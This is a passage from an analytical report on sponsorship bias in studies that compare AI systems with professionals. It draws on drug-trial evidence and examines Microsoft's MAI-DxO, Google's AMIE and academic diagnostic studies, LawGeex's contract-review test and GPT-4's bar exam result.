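A sponsored trial can choose a suitable comparator drug but give it at the wrong dose. Heres and colleagues noticed that trials sponsored by risperidone's competitors allowed up to 12 milligrams a day, although studies in the 1990s had found that the best range was 4 to 8 and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Trials of olanzapine often stopped at 15 milligrams and so excluded the most effective dose, 20. In comparisons with human professionals, the time limit and the resources allowed are the equivalent of the dose. Some drugs also need a slow build-up to the full dose, which puts them at a disadvantage in a short trial. A doctor or programmer who spends the first half-hour learning unfamiliar test software has a similar disadvantage.

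Heres and colleagues called their list of causes speculative, and later evidence supports some caution about it. Oostrom found no systematic difference in dosage between sponsored and other trials of the same drugs. The recorded features of the trials and patients together accounted for only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, with an uncertainty range of −38% to 45%. Unrecorded features, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could account for more.

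Entry criteria can put one side at a disadvantage before a trial starts. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when newer drugs began to compete with it, so some patients in trials comparing them may already have tried risperidone without success. The reports seldom made clear whether the researchers had excluded such patients. A test comparing AI with doctors has the same flaw if it uses cases that baffled the doctors who first saw them, because only the doctors' failures determined which cases were included.

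Researchers can choose outcomes that favour the sponsor. In two of the trials that Heres and colleagues reviewed, a drug counted as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of its rival's effect. Other reports described the sponsor's successes in detail and put unfavourable results in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. One long trial kept only the patients who had responded in the first phase and then measured further improvement. An AI developer would do much the same by dropping the tasks on which its system crashed or refused to answer. It could also use a rubric that gives most of the points for completeness, which would favour a system that writes long answers over a busy professional who writes short ones.

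Unpublished results may matter more than any of these. When Oostrom added the unpublished trials that were available, the sponsorship effect shrank by a fifth. But many more were missing, as only 23% of 163 registered antidepressant trials had results in the data. If the missing trials resembled the available unpublished ones, publishing everything would remove about 50% to 90% of the effect, depending on how many are missing. These estimates are rough and rest on strong assumptions. The sponsorship effect also fell after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require trial registration, although other rules and habits changed at the same time.

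This mechanism could easily be stronger in AI. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, involves many hospitals and is hard to hide. An AI developer can run its system on a set of test cases over a weekend without outsiders learning about the versions that did badly. Testing human professionals costs more, but the developer can reuse one set of their scores for any number of AI versions.

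### Studies that found no sponsorship effect

Kakazu and colleagues reviewed trials of a software product and found no significant association between the developer's involvement and how well patients slept afterwards. Trials with developer involvement were of lower methodological quality, the reverse of the usual pattern in drug trials. The review could have missed a moderate effect because it included only 28 comparisons, and in only one did every author work for the company.

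In a larger dental study, *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026) examined 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom-tooth surgery and also found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results. However, 111 of the 127 sponsored trials (87%) had statistically significant results, compared with 76 of the 98 unsponsored ones (78%). The statistical test also included trials with unclear or undisclosed funding, and 42% of all the reports did not mention funding. Most of the sponsored trials used a placebo, which a standard painkiller should beat regardless of who funds the trial.

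Animal research provides a counterexample. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies that industry had not sponsored. Even so, 95% of the industry-sponsored papers drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 75% of the others. The industry-sponsored estimates were probably smaller because a company about to spend heavily on human trials needs to know whether its drug works, while academic researchers have more to gain from a striking result. An AI developer may likewise judge its system realistically in private tests before a release, even when it does not do so in published comparisons.

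### How AI studies report their human baselines

The first large reviews of AI against clinicians covered systems that read medical images. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) included 82 studies. Only 14 of them tested the AI and the professionals on the same sample of images from outside the AI's training data, and in those the two were about equally accurate. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies, in which the typical human group consisted of four experts. Of the 81 abstracts, 61 included a claim that the AI was at least as good as the clinicians. Today's AI systems are far more capable than those in either review, but the weaknesses in the human half of the studies are less dated, because a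 better model does not fix a small comparison group.

The audit in *HumanVQA* shows that poor reporting is still common in AI research. It found a time limit in only one of 49 human baselines for image-and-text tests. Twenty-eight of the 101 papers it covers gave a human score without saying how many people had taken the test, and only one gave the screen resolution. The auditors stressed that missing documentation does not prove the original studies were careless.

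They then tried to reproduce three of the published human scores with new participants, who saw the question first and could look at the images for as long as they wanted. The new participants scored 87.5% on Winoground, a test of matching captions to pictures, close to the published 89.5%. They scored 82.5% on MMVP, another visual test, compared with the published 95.7%, and 60.6% on V*, which asks about small details in large images, compared with the published 98.95%. The published figures aren't necessarily wrong, because the new participants answered a sample of questions in a simplified format and could not zoom in.

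The two human scores that did not reproduce were higher than the new ones, which made AI look worse by comparison. People who introduce a test have a reason to welcome high human scores, because a test that is easy for people and hard for machines looks worth using. A company that sells an AI system, by contrast, would prefer a low human baseline.

For each paper, the auditors recorded the human score, the number of participants and the viewing conditions, but not who had paid for the test or whether any author worked for an AI developer. Their audit therefore documents gaps in reporting but doesn't measure sponsor bias.

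### Do the findings carry over to AI?

There are good reasons to expect developer-run comparisons to favor the sponsor at least as much as drug trials do. Developers can run private tests at little cost, they both build and operate the product, and the professionals have no sponsor of their own. Oostrom also found larger sponsorship effects for drugs that had bigger markets or were among the first of their class. AI products often have both features. However, impressive trial results can themselves increase sales, which weakens the evidence from market size.

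Outsiders can rerun an AI model on published tasks for a tiny fraction of the cost of repeating a drug trial, so a developer that exaggerates its system's score is more likely to be caught than a drug company that exaggerates a trial result. The human baseline is harder to check, because repeating it still means recruiting and paying professionals. By the time a careful study appears, developers have often replaced the model it tested with a better one, so even a sponsored result may understate what the current product can do.

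The size of the AI's lead also matters. Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would cut the gap between a sponsored drug and its rivals by about half. Nobody has shown that the same reduction applies to AI, but if it did, a reported lead of 4 points would shrink to 2, too little to act on, while a lead of 40 points would still be 20. Sponsor bias is therefore a good reason to doubt a narrow lead, but not to dismiss a large one unless the human participants worked under plainly unrealistic conditions.

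A direct estimate of developer bias would have to copy Oostrom's design, comparing the same version of an AI system with the same profession in several studies, some run by its developer and others by groups with no stake or an opposite one. However, an AI system's performance depends on the prompts and tools each group uses, while a pill has the same contents in every trial. A larger lead in the developer's studies could therefore reflect better prompts and tools instead of bias. Heres and colleagues mention a mild version of this problem in drug research, where company scientists know their own product in more detail than anyone else. Separating the two explanations would require the developer to share its prompts and tools so that every group could test the system in the same way.

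## Medicine: AI and doctors on simulated cases

Medicine comes closest to having the studies needed to estimate developer bias directly. Microsoft, Google and a group of researchers based mainly in Boston have all tested AI on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and in all three studies the AI did better than doctors working alone. The groups tested different AI systems, so their results can't isolate the effect of sponsorship. But the results show how much the AI's lead depends on which patients the test includes and what the doctors may look up.

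Developers made such claims before today's language models existed. In 2018 Babylon, a London company that sold online consultations, announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying exam for British general practitioners. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%, but that is the minimum for qualifying and doesn't show how practising doctors would have scored. Babylon also compared its software with seven doctors on written cases. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong objected in *The Lancet* that doctors, not patients, had entered the symptoms, that Babylon had done no significance tests, and that one doctor's poor performance had skewed the result in the software's favour.

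### How Microsoft's 2025 test worked

Microsoft's study was far more careful. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 NEJM case records from 2017 to 2025 into interactive exercises. They took consecutive cases, so they could not pick the ones that suited their system. Most earlier tests had given an AI the whole case at once. Here the doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to find out the rest:

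1. The doctor or AI asks questions about the patient's history and examination, orders specific tests, or commits to a diagnosis.
2. A language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) looks up each request in the full case file and reveals only what that question or test would have shown. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results.
3. Another OpenAI model, o3, acts as judge. It compares the final diagnosis with the published one and gives it 1 to 5 points under a rubric that doctors wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.
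4. A cost estimator charges $300 for each visit and prices the tests from a large US health system's 2023 list.

Doctors and AI systems often ask for something the published case doesn't mention. In early trials the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, so participants could tell they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent plausible results instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses, some real and some invented, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

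That check is reassuring about leaks, but the Gatekeeper has the correct diagnosis when it invents a result. In a sample transcript that Nori and colleagues published, the system tested for Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells build up in the organs, by ordering a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. The Gatekeeper invented textbook findings for both, whereas real biopsies are sometimes inconclusive. Clear-cut results favor anyone who can name the right confirmatory test for a rare disease, and a language model can probably do this more easily than a family doctor, who would normally leave the choice to a specialist.

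Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper alternatives, and one checks the output for errors. The most accurate version ran several of these panels on each case and had another panel choose among their answers. Using o3 as the language model, it solved 85.5% of the cases.

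That score was mostly due to OpenAI's model, o3, which solved 78.6% of the cases with only a short generic prompt. The standard single-panel version of MAI-DxO raised this to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, but it cut the cost of tests by 40%. Weaker models gained more from the five roles. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so it stood to gain if either company's part of the system did well.

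### The doctors and their cases

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors questioned the same Gatekeeper by text chat. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on each case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. They got an average of 19.9% of their cases right, and the best doctor got 41%.

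The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's published score covers all 304. This mismatch made little difference, because the standard version of MAI-DxO did slightly better on those 56 (83.9%) than on the full set. Few developers' studies guard so well against inflated AI scores. Microsoft's developers kept the 56 cases hidden from themselves until they had settled the system's design, so they could not tune it to those cases. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, which makes it unlikely that the AI had memorised the answers.

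The task pool is harder to defend as a sample of medicine. NEJM publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Every patient in the test has something seriously wrong, and each case has a published diagnosis. Doctors are right to suspect common illnesses first in a clinic, but doing so lowers their scores on this test. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the test was about "finding zebras, not recognising horses", a reference to the medical saying that hoofbeats usually mean horses.

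Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms because their test included no healthy patients. Suppose one patient in 100 has a rare disease, and a system detects 80% of these cases but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 patients, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right. It could still score 80% on a test of only rare diseases. The researchers' test could not show whether MAI-DxO has this problem.

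The researchers recruited only generalists because the cases range across all of medicine and no single specialist could cover them. But in practice a generalist would refer most of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues concede this and ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual doctors or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". Their system imitated a team, and its most accurate version combined several such teams.

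The researchers could have estimated how a group of doctors would do without recruiting anyone else. The 21 doctors produced 764 diagnoses, nearly 14 for each case. Researchers could combine the answers for each case and check how often the most common one was correct. Voting can help even when most doctors are wrong, if there are hundreds of possible diseases. If four doctors name the right disease and the other ten each name a different wrong one, the right one is still the most common answer. Barnett and colleagues' work on pooled diagnoses, described earlier, suggests that this would raise the doctors' score, although probably not to 80%.

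Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked the doctors to finish as many cases as possible during the study period, which encourages speed. The doctors averaged 36 cases each, or about seven hours of work, and did not learn which of their answers were right. Doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so any who hurried and ordered fewer tests may have scored lower. Measuring this effect would require giving some doctors, say, five cases and others forty in the same amount of time.

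### Why the doctors could not look anything up

The most criticized rule barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or other outside sources. King and Nori (2025) confirm in Microsoft's announcement of the study, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the doctors also could not consult colleagues or textbooks. They describe this as a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

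Nori and colleagues had two valid reasons for the ban. The original cases are online, so a doctor might find the answer by searching for the symptoms, and the doctors' score would then partly measure their searching skills. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and a doctor who read one would no longer be working without AI.

But these reasons apply only to the open internet. The researchers could have let doctors consult a printed textbook from 2023, an offline copy of a clinical reference work, or colleagues who had not read the case. None of these could have revealed the published answer to a case from 2025.

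Raw performance also means something different for each side. A language model has learned from a large part of the medical literature in training and can draw on it during the test. Doctors know they can look up rare diseases, so they memorise less about them. A test without references therefore takes away something doctors rely on at work and leaves the AI with almost everything it would normally have. It is a reasonable way to study human memory, but a poor guide to whether a hospital would get better diagnoses from the AI than from its staff.

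### A judge from the same family

The judge, o3, was also the model behind the most accurate version of MAI-DxO. Language models sometimes give higher scores to answers that resemble their own, so o3 might have scored diagnoses in its own style too high. It could also have made the same mistakes as the system about which details matter.

To check this, doctors at Microsoft graded all 56 test diagnoses from the most accurate system and 56 that the human participants had given. Nori and colleagues measured agreement between the doctors and the judge with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. The doctors and the judge disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of these the doctors thought the judge had been too strict.

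Five disagreements cannot explain a lead of more than 60 points. Even if all five had concerned the AI's answers, and the judge had wrongly marked every one correct, fixing the errors would have lowered the AI's score on the 56 cases by only 9 points. A check by outside doctors who did not know the source of each diagnosis would be more convincing than one by Microsoft's staff. Still, this choice probably distorted the results less than the others did, even though it looks the worst.

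### From the paper to the headline

King and Nori announced that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the doctors' rate, and did so more cost-effectively. The 85% and the savings come from different versions of the system. The version that scored 85.5% ordered tests costing $7,184 per case, about 2.4 times the doctors' $2,963. A budget-conscious version spent $2,396, or 19% less than the doctors, and scored 79.9%. That is still about four times the doctors' score, so Microsoft could have made nearly the same claim about a single version.

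The description of the doctors also became vaguer. The paper's abstract compares MAI-DxO with "generalist physicians". King and Nori wrote of "experienced physicians", which is true but suggests people who regularly handle such cases. When Mikhail (2025) covered the study for *Fortune* in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, the headline was that the AI diagnosed complex cases four times more accurately than "doctors". King and Nori mentioned that the doctors worked without references or colleagues, but only near the end of the announcement.

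Microsoft had commercial reasons to want the result noticed. King and Nori reported more than 50 million health-related sessions a day across its consumer products, including the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant. The company had launched a consumer health effort at the end of 2024.

### What changed in 2026

Microsoft published a revised study in *Science* in October 2026, and this time some doctors could use references. Doctors solved 36% of the NEJM cases with textbooks and online sources and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). MAI-DxO solved 83%. Microsoft also added more typical cases from emergency departments, on which the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

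The ratio of the AI's score to the doctors' score changes as follows:

- 2025, without references: 85.5 / 19.9 ≈ 4.3
- 2026, without references: 83 / 22 ≈ 3.8
- 2026, with references: 83 / 36 ≈ 2.3
- 2026, emergency cases: 80 / 47 ≈ 1.7

References raised the doctors' score by 14 percentage points, or nearly two thirds, which accounts for most of the fall from 4.3 to 2.3. The rest comes from slightly different scores in the condition without references. A critic who said in 2025 that the ban on references roughly doubled the AI's apparent advantage would have exaggerated only slightly. Even with references, the doctors trailed the AI by 47 points, so the ban did not create the advantage.

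If many doctors had found the published cases online, as Microsoft originally worried they would, they should have scored much higher than 36%. Either few of them found the answers or the researchers managed to block access to them, so it was possible to let doctors use references without ruining the test.

Ratios can make a lead look more dramatic when the doctors' score is low. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the ratio both without references (about 3.7) and with them. But a line above the article applies the 3.7 to rare diseases and emergencies together, although the ratio for emergency cases was only 1.7. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) uses the more cautious "more than twice as accurate" and specifies general physicians.

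Comparing the AI's scores between the two years is harder, because the models changed too. The most accurate system of 2025 ran on o3, while the *Science* paper also covers GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026), in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, retells one of the paper's examples, about a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 by itself investigated nerve disease and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. The researchers chose this example, so it shows what the five roles are for but not how often they help.

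The AI's score on the NEJM cases was 2.5 points lower than the highest figure from 2025, despite newer models. This is probably because the two headline figures describe different configurations, with the 2025 figure coming from the expensive version with several panels. It would be a mistake to conclude that the technology had stopped improving or that better doctors explain the narrower ratio.

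The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary medicine than the NEJM ratio. The AI did about equally well on both sets, but the doctors did much better on the emergency cases, which involved typical patients, than on the NEJM cases, even when they had references for the latter. This is the same effect of task mix as in the earlier worked example, but in real data. The AI's lead might shrink further among patients in a family doctor's waiting room, many of whom have nothing seriously wrong, but neither study has scores for such patients.

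Microsoft did not test specialists. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) warned that the study was a simulation and that the doctors weren't specialists working together. 박 cites a similar objection from the technology site TechCrunch, that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. Microsoft next plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. That would replace the Gatekeeper with real patients, who forget things, contradict themselves and leave out embarrassing details.

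### Google let doctors search

Google had already shown that a developer could let doctors use references in such a test. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested the company's medical model, AMIE, on 302 published NEJM cases. They first released their results in 2023, well before Microsoft's study. Two of the 20 clinicians read each case, and both began by listing possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and standard medical resources, while the other used those resources and AMIE.

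The measure was whether the correct diagnosis appeared in the top ten. AMIE alone included it in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for clinicians without help. Clinicians with search reached 44.4%, and those who also had AMIE reached 51.7%. Search therefore cut AMIE's lead over clinicians from about 25 points to 15, and the ratio of their scores from 1.8 to 1.3.

Clinicians in Google's study gained about 11 points from using references, close to the 14 points in Microsoft's later study. The agreement is useful because the tests differed. Google's clinicians read the full case and could list ten diseases, while Microsoft's had to ask for information and commit to one diagnosis. Google's figure may slightly overstate the benefit, since its clinicians always searched on their second attempt and might have improved simply by thinking for longer.

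Google had as much reason as Microsoft to favour its own model, but its comparison was more generous to the clinicians, so a conflict of interest did not make either company's choice inevitable. Nori and colleagues rightly criticised the Google study for giving the AI all the information at once, but their discussion of it does not mention that its clinicians could search. Someone who read only the 2025 Microsoft paper could easily think that barring references was the only practical way to use published cases.

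Google's study also measured how well doctors do with the AI, which Microsoft's did not. They did better with AMIE than with search alone, but worse than AMIE on its own. Clinicians may have rejected some of its correct suggestions. For a hospital that intends to keep its doctors, the 7-point difference between doctors with AMIE and doctors with search is more relevant than AMIE's 25-point lead over doctors with no resources.

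### An academic team and real emergency patients

In April 2026, *Science* published a study of an OpenAI model by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, researchers from outside the company. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes them as based at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel. In the most realistic of their several experiments, they randomly selected 76 patients whom Beth Israel's emergency department had already treated. The AI and two experienced hospital doctors gave diagnoses based on the same information from the patients' records. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing where they came from.

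*Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the model o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for the doctors. o1 was several generations old by the time the study appeared, so a current model would probably have done better. But the human baseline came from only two doctors, and o1's lead over the better one was about nine of the 76 cases.

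In another experiment, researchers graded written explanations of a diagnosis and the next steps. The AI, o1, earned a perfect score on 98% of cases, compared with 35% for experienced doctors. However, the doctors' scores came from an earlier study, and the rubric may have favoured longer answers, since doctors don't write down every possibility they consider.

Critics of an early version of this work included Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, who pointed out that some of its cases came from NEJM Healer, a teaching platform for trainees, and were easier than the journal's published cases. They also objected that the researchers gave the model a finished summary instead of making it gather information. The emergency experiment has a related weakness, because nurses and doctors had already examined the patients and decided what to record. The AI interpreted their notes but did not have to notice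 that someone looked pale or was short of breath.

The experiment also leaves out much of what emergency doctors do. When a patient arrives, the doctor has to find out whether anything could kill them in the next few hours. A doctor who rules out a heart attack and admits the patient for more tests may have done everything right without naming the final diagnosis. The two doctors in the comparison practised internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues called for prospective trials, which would follow new patients from the start and measure whether AI improves their care.

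The team had not built the model it was testing, which removes one important conflict of interest, but it did have ties to Microsoft. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, co-wrote both this study and the 2025 paper on MAI-DxO. Nori and colleagues also thank Adam Rodman, a senior author of this study, for sharing insights, and Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Rodman's hospital. Such ties are normal in a small field and don't make the results wrong, but anyone who cites the study as independent confirmation of Microsoft's work should mention them.

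### What agreement between the studies shows

All of these comparisons favour the AI, by very different margins:

| Comparison | AI | Doctors | AI's lead (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2025, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 | 4.3 |
| Microsoft 2026, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.8 |
| Microsoft 2026, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |
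| Google, no references | 59.1% | 33.6% | 25.5 | 1.8 |
| Google, with search | 59.1% | 44.4% | 14.7 | 1.3 |
| Brodeur, early emergency cases | 67% | 50–55% | 12–17 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Brodeur, written reasoning | 98% | 35% | 63 | 2.8 |

The AI's lead differs by 16 to 21 points between the Microsoft and Brodeur results for emergency cases. This difference can't be attributed to sponsorship from the table alone, because Microsoft's system was also newer, had different patients, and could ask for tests.

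The variation within each group's work is more informative. The AI's lead ranges from 33 to 66 points in Microsoft's studies and from 12 to 63 in the academic one. The choice of task or resource condition changed the result more than sponsorship typically does in drug trials. An academic team with no product to sell would have reported a lead as striking as Microsoft's if it had published only its written-reasoning experiment.

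The studies agree on who did better, which is good evidence that Microsoft's conflict of interest did not create the AI's lead on written cases. A team that had not built the model it tested also found a lead, using real patients and blinded graders, and Google found one even when clinicians could search. All three results count against the view that doctors working alone outperform the best AI systems on such cases, and the systems have improved since most of these tests.

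Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence against errors they share. Each study gave the AI information that clinicians had already collected and put into words. The doctors in these studies could not examine patients and did not work in teams of specialists. If these conditions favour AI, they favour it in every study, whoever funded it. The AMA raised a similar objection to simulations in its reply to the *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and Khosla. More studies of the same kind would not answer that objection, just as testing more cases doesn't correct a biased task pool.

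Academic researchers don't always judge AI favourably. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the plausible alternatives, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's finding that AMIE was strong at producing such lists, because Google's measure gave full credit to a list that included the right disease even if it left out others that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

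Rao and colleagues' overall score also penalises uneven performance. They plotted accuracy in five parts of clinical reasoning as the corners of a polygon and measured its area. A model that scores 90% in four parts and 30% in the fifth averages 78%, but on equally spaced axes its polygon covers only 59% of the largest possible area. A hospital that wants a second opinion on a final diagnosis might reasonably prefer the average, while one that wants the AI to manage a case from start to finish should worry about the weak part.

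박 reports that Microsoft has promised to share its evaluation code and cost estimator with researchers. An academic group could then test specialists, pairs of doctors, or doctors using MAI-DxO on Microsoft's own exercises, if it also got permission to use the NEJM cases. If a team of specialists allowed to use references reached 70% accuracy, the AI would still be ahead, but its accuracy would be about 1.2 times theirs.

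## Law: AI and lawyers marked against an answer key

The medical studies used cases with a known diagnosis, so graders could check each answer against it. Legal work seldom has a single known answer, because two competent lawyers can read the same clause differently. Researchers who compare AI with lawyers therefore usually ask experts to write an answer key first, and graders or a computer program then check how much of it each side reproduced. Scoring this way is quick and fairly consistent, but whoever writes the key has a lot of influence over the result.

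### Precision, recall and the F-measure

When the task is to spot issues in a document, researchers normally use three measures. **Precision** is the share of the flagged issues that appear in the key. **Recall** is the share of the key's issues that someone flagged. The **F-measure** combines them in a way that gives a low score if either is low:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

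Suppose the key for a contract lists 10 issues. A program flags nine of them and nothing else, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 90% and its F-measure is 95%. A lawyer flags eight of the 10, plus two points that are not in the key. The lawyer's precision, recall and F-measure are all 80%.

If the lawyer's two extra points were real problems that the experts had overlooked, a corrected key would list 12 issues. The lawyer would have found 10 of them with no false alarms, for a recall of 83% and an F-measure of 91%. The program would still have found nine, so its recall would fall to 75% and its F-measure to 86%. With the same answers as before, the lawyer would lead by 5 points instead of trailing by 15.

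The F-measure also treats all issues as equally important. A company that overlooks an unlimited indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) could lose millions, while checking a false alarm might take five minutes. Weighted versions can favour recall, but someone has to choose the weights.

### LawGeex and the five contracts

LawGeex, a Tel Aviv company that sold contract-review software, ran the best-known test of this kind and announced the result in *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018). Twenty US-trained lawyers and the company's software looked for issues in five non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which businesses promise to keep each other's information secret. The software averaged 94% and the lawyers 85%. These percentages are F-measures, as the legal technology blog Prism Legal pointed out. The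 lawyers took 92 minutes on average to review all five contracts, and the software took 26 seconds.

The software was far more specialised than today's language models, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The test's design is still worth examining because later tests copied much of it.

LawGeex designed several parts of its test well. ABA Journal's *AI software is more accurate, faster than attorneys when assessing NDAs* reports that the company wanted to avoid the criticisms of an earlier contest in London, where CaseCrunch's software had beaten over 100 lawyers at predicting the outcomes of insurance complaints. Critics said those lawyers did not specialise in the subject and the software had received the complete dataset. LawGeex recruited lawyers with contract experience and used real NDAs, from companies including Cargill and Pacific Gas & Electric, that its software had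 not seen. It also set a generous time limit, which was four hours according to RankRed's *AI Beats Top Lawyers In Spotting Risks In Everyday Business Contracts*. The slowest lawyer took 156 minutes.

LawGeex wrote the answer key with a team of law professors and experienced lawyers, whom it named. The team chose the issues that should appear in a standard NDA, of which there were 30, according to RankRed.

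The choice of NDAs probably helped the software most. LawGeex had trained it on tens of thousands of them, according to NVIDIA, whose chips LawGeex used. It was reasonable to test the product on the work it was built for, and NDAs are common enough for the result to interest buyers. But they are also unusually repetitive, so the study offers little evidence about merger agreements or software licences. LawGeex still advertised the result as one about "everyday business contracts".

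The company also described the lawyers generously. LawGeex's *20 Top Lawyers Beaten by Legal AI* introduced them as top corporate lawyers with decades of experience, then quoted nine of them. One of the nine was a contracts administrator, and two had left law firms to found companies. One of these founders said the experiment had helped keep his legal skills intact. These three people can review an NDA, but few clients would consider them top lawyers.

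The best lawyers did about as well as the software. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that two of them averaged 95%, a point more than LawGeex's program. TOP500's *AI Proves to Be the Best Legal Mind for Contract Reviews* gives the top lawyer's score as 94% and the lowest as 67%. On either account, the software's main advantage was consistency. One lawyer found only 55% of the relevant issues in one contract, which would matter to a company that sends its NDAs to whichever lawyer is free.

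### What issue-spotting leaves out

Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, accepted LawGeex's figures but questioned how much they meant. In *Automated Review of Contracts* (Adams on Contract Drafting), he objected that the lawyers had to work from experience alone. A company that took NDAs seriously would give its reviewers a checklist. The software had something similar, because people had trained it to recognise particular legal concepts. LawGeex could have measured the effect by giving half the lawyers a one-page list of common NDA issues. Some of the 9-point gap might have disappeared, since a checklist mainly keeps people from forgetting things.

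Gillian Hadfield, a law professor on the team that chose the issues, argued that the study understated the benefit of AI. She told Legal Futures that the lawyers in the test gave the contracts their full attention, but lawyers at work review them in a hurry or while waiting for a plane. Her objection is plausible for overworked legal departments, and the objection about checklists is plausible for well-organised ones.

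Adams's second objection was that the issues were very broad. One was whether the contract contained a no-soliciting clause, which restricts one company from recruiting the other's staff. Finding the clause earned the point, but the client needs to know whether it bans all hiring or only active recruitment, and whether to accept it. The key also gave no credit for noticing faults in drafting, such as wording something as an obligation when it should be a condition.

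Adams even thought the key contained a mistake. One heading used the phrase "public domain" for publicly available information, and Adams insisted that the phrase refers only to intellectual property. He later added a note calling his own view insufficiently nuanced. If a specialist on contract wording can change his mind about a two-word phrase, a key for five contracts must contain some debatable answers. Prism Legal argued more generally that expert lawyers often disagree, so human judgment is an unreliable standard for measuring other human judgments. If two teams wrote separate keys for the same contracts, the difference between the keys would show how much of a 9-point lead to take seriously.

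Adams has a competing interest too, because he has worked as chief content officer of LegalSifter, which also sells contract-review software. But readers can judge his examples without trusting him, and he called both companies' products welcome innovations.

LawGeex warned in its full report that its technology was not meant to work as a standalone tool, but it ended its blog post about the defeated lawyers by urging readers to automate their contract review.

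### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The most famous claim about AI's legal ability came from OpenAI. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) put the company's new model in the top 10% of people who take the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half the exam's marks are for 200 multiple-choice questions and half are for written answers.

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), who ran the exam in collaboration with OpenAI, describe their method in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Two of the four authors, Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao, worked for the legal software company Casetext, which Arredondo had co-founded. Casetext had just launched a legal assistant, CoCounsel, which the company confirmed ran on GPT-4 (LawSites, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again*, 2023). So both OpenAI and Casetext stood to gain from a good score. Casetext publicised its employees' part in the study.

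The bar exam score itself has held up fairly well. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 297 out of 400, above the 270 needed to pass in most of the states that use the exam. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for the average student. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam and got 75.6%.

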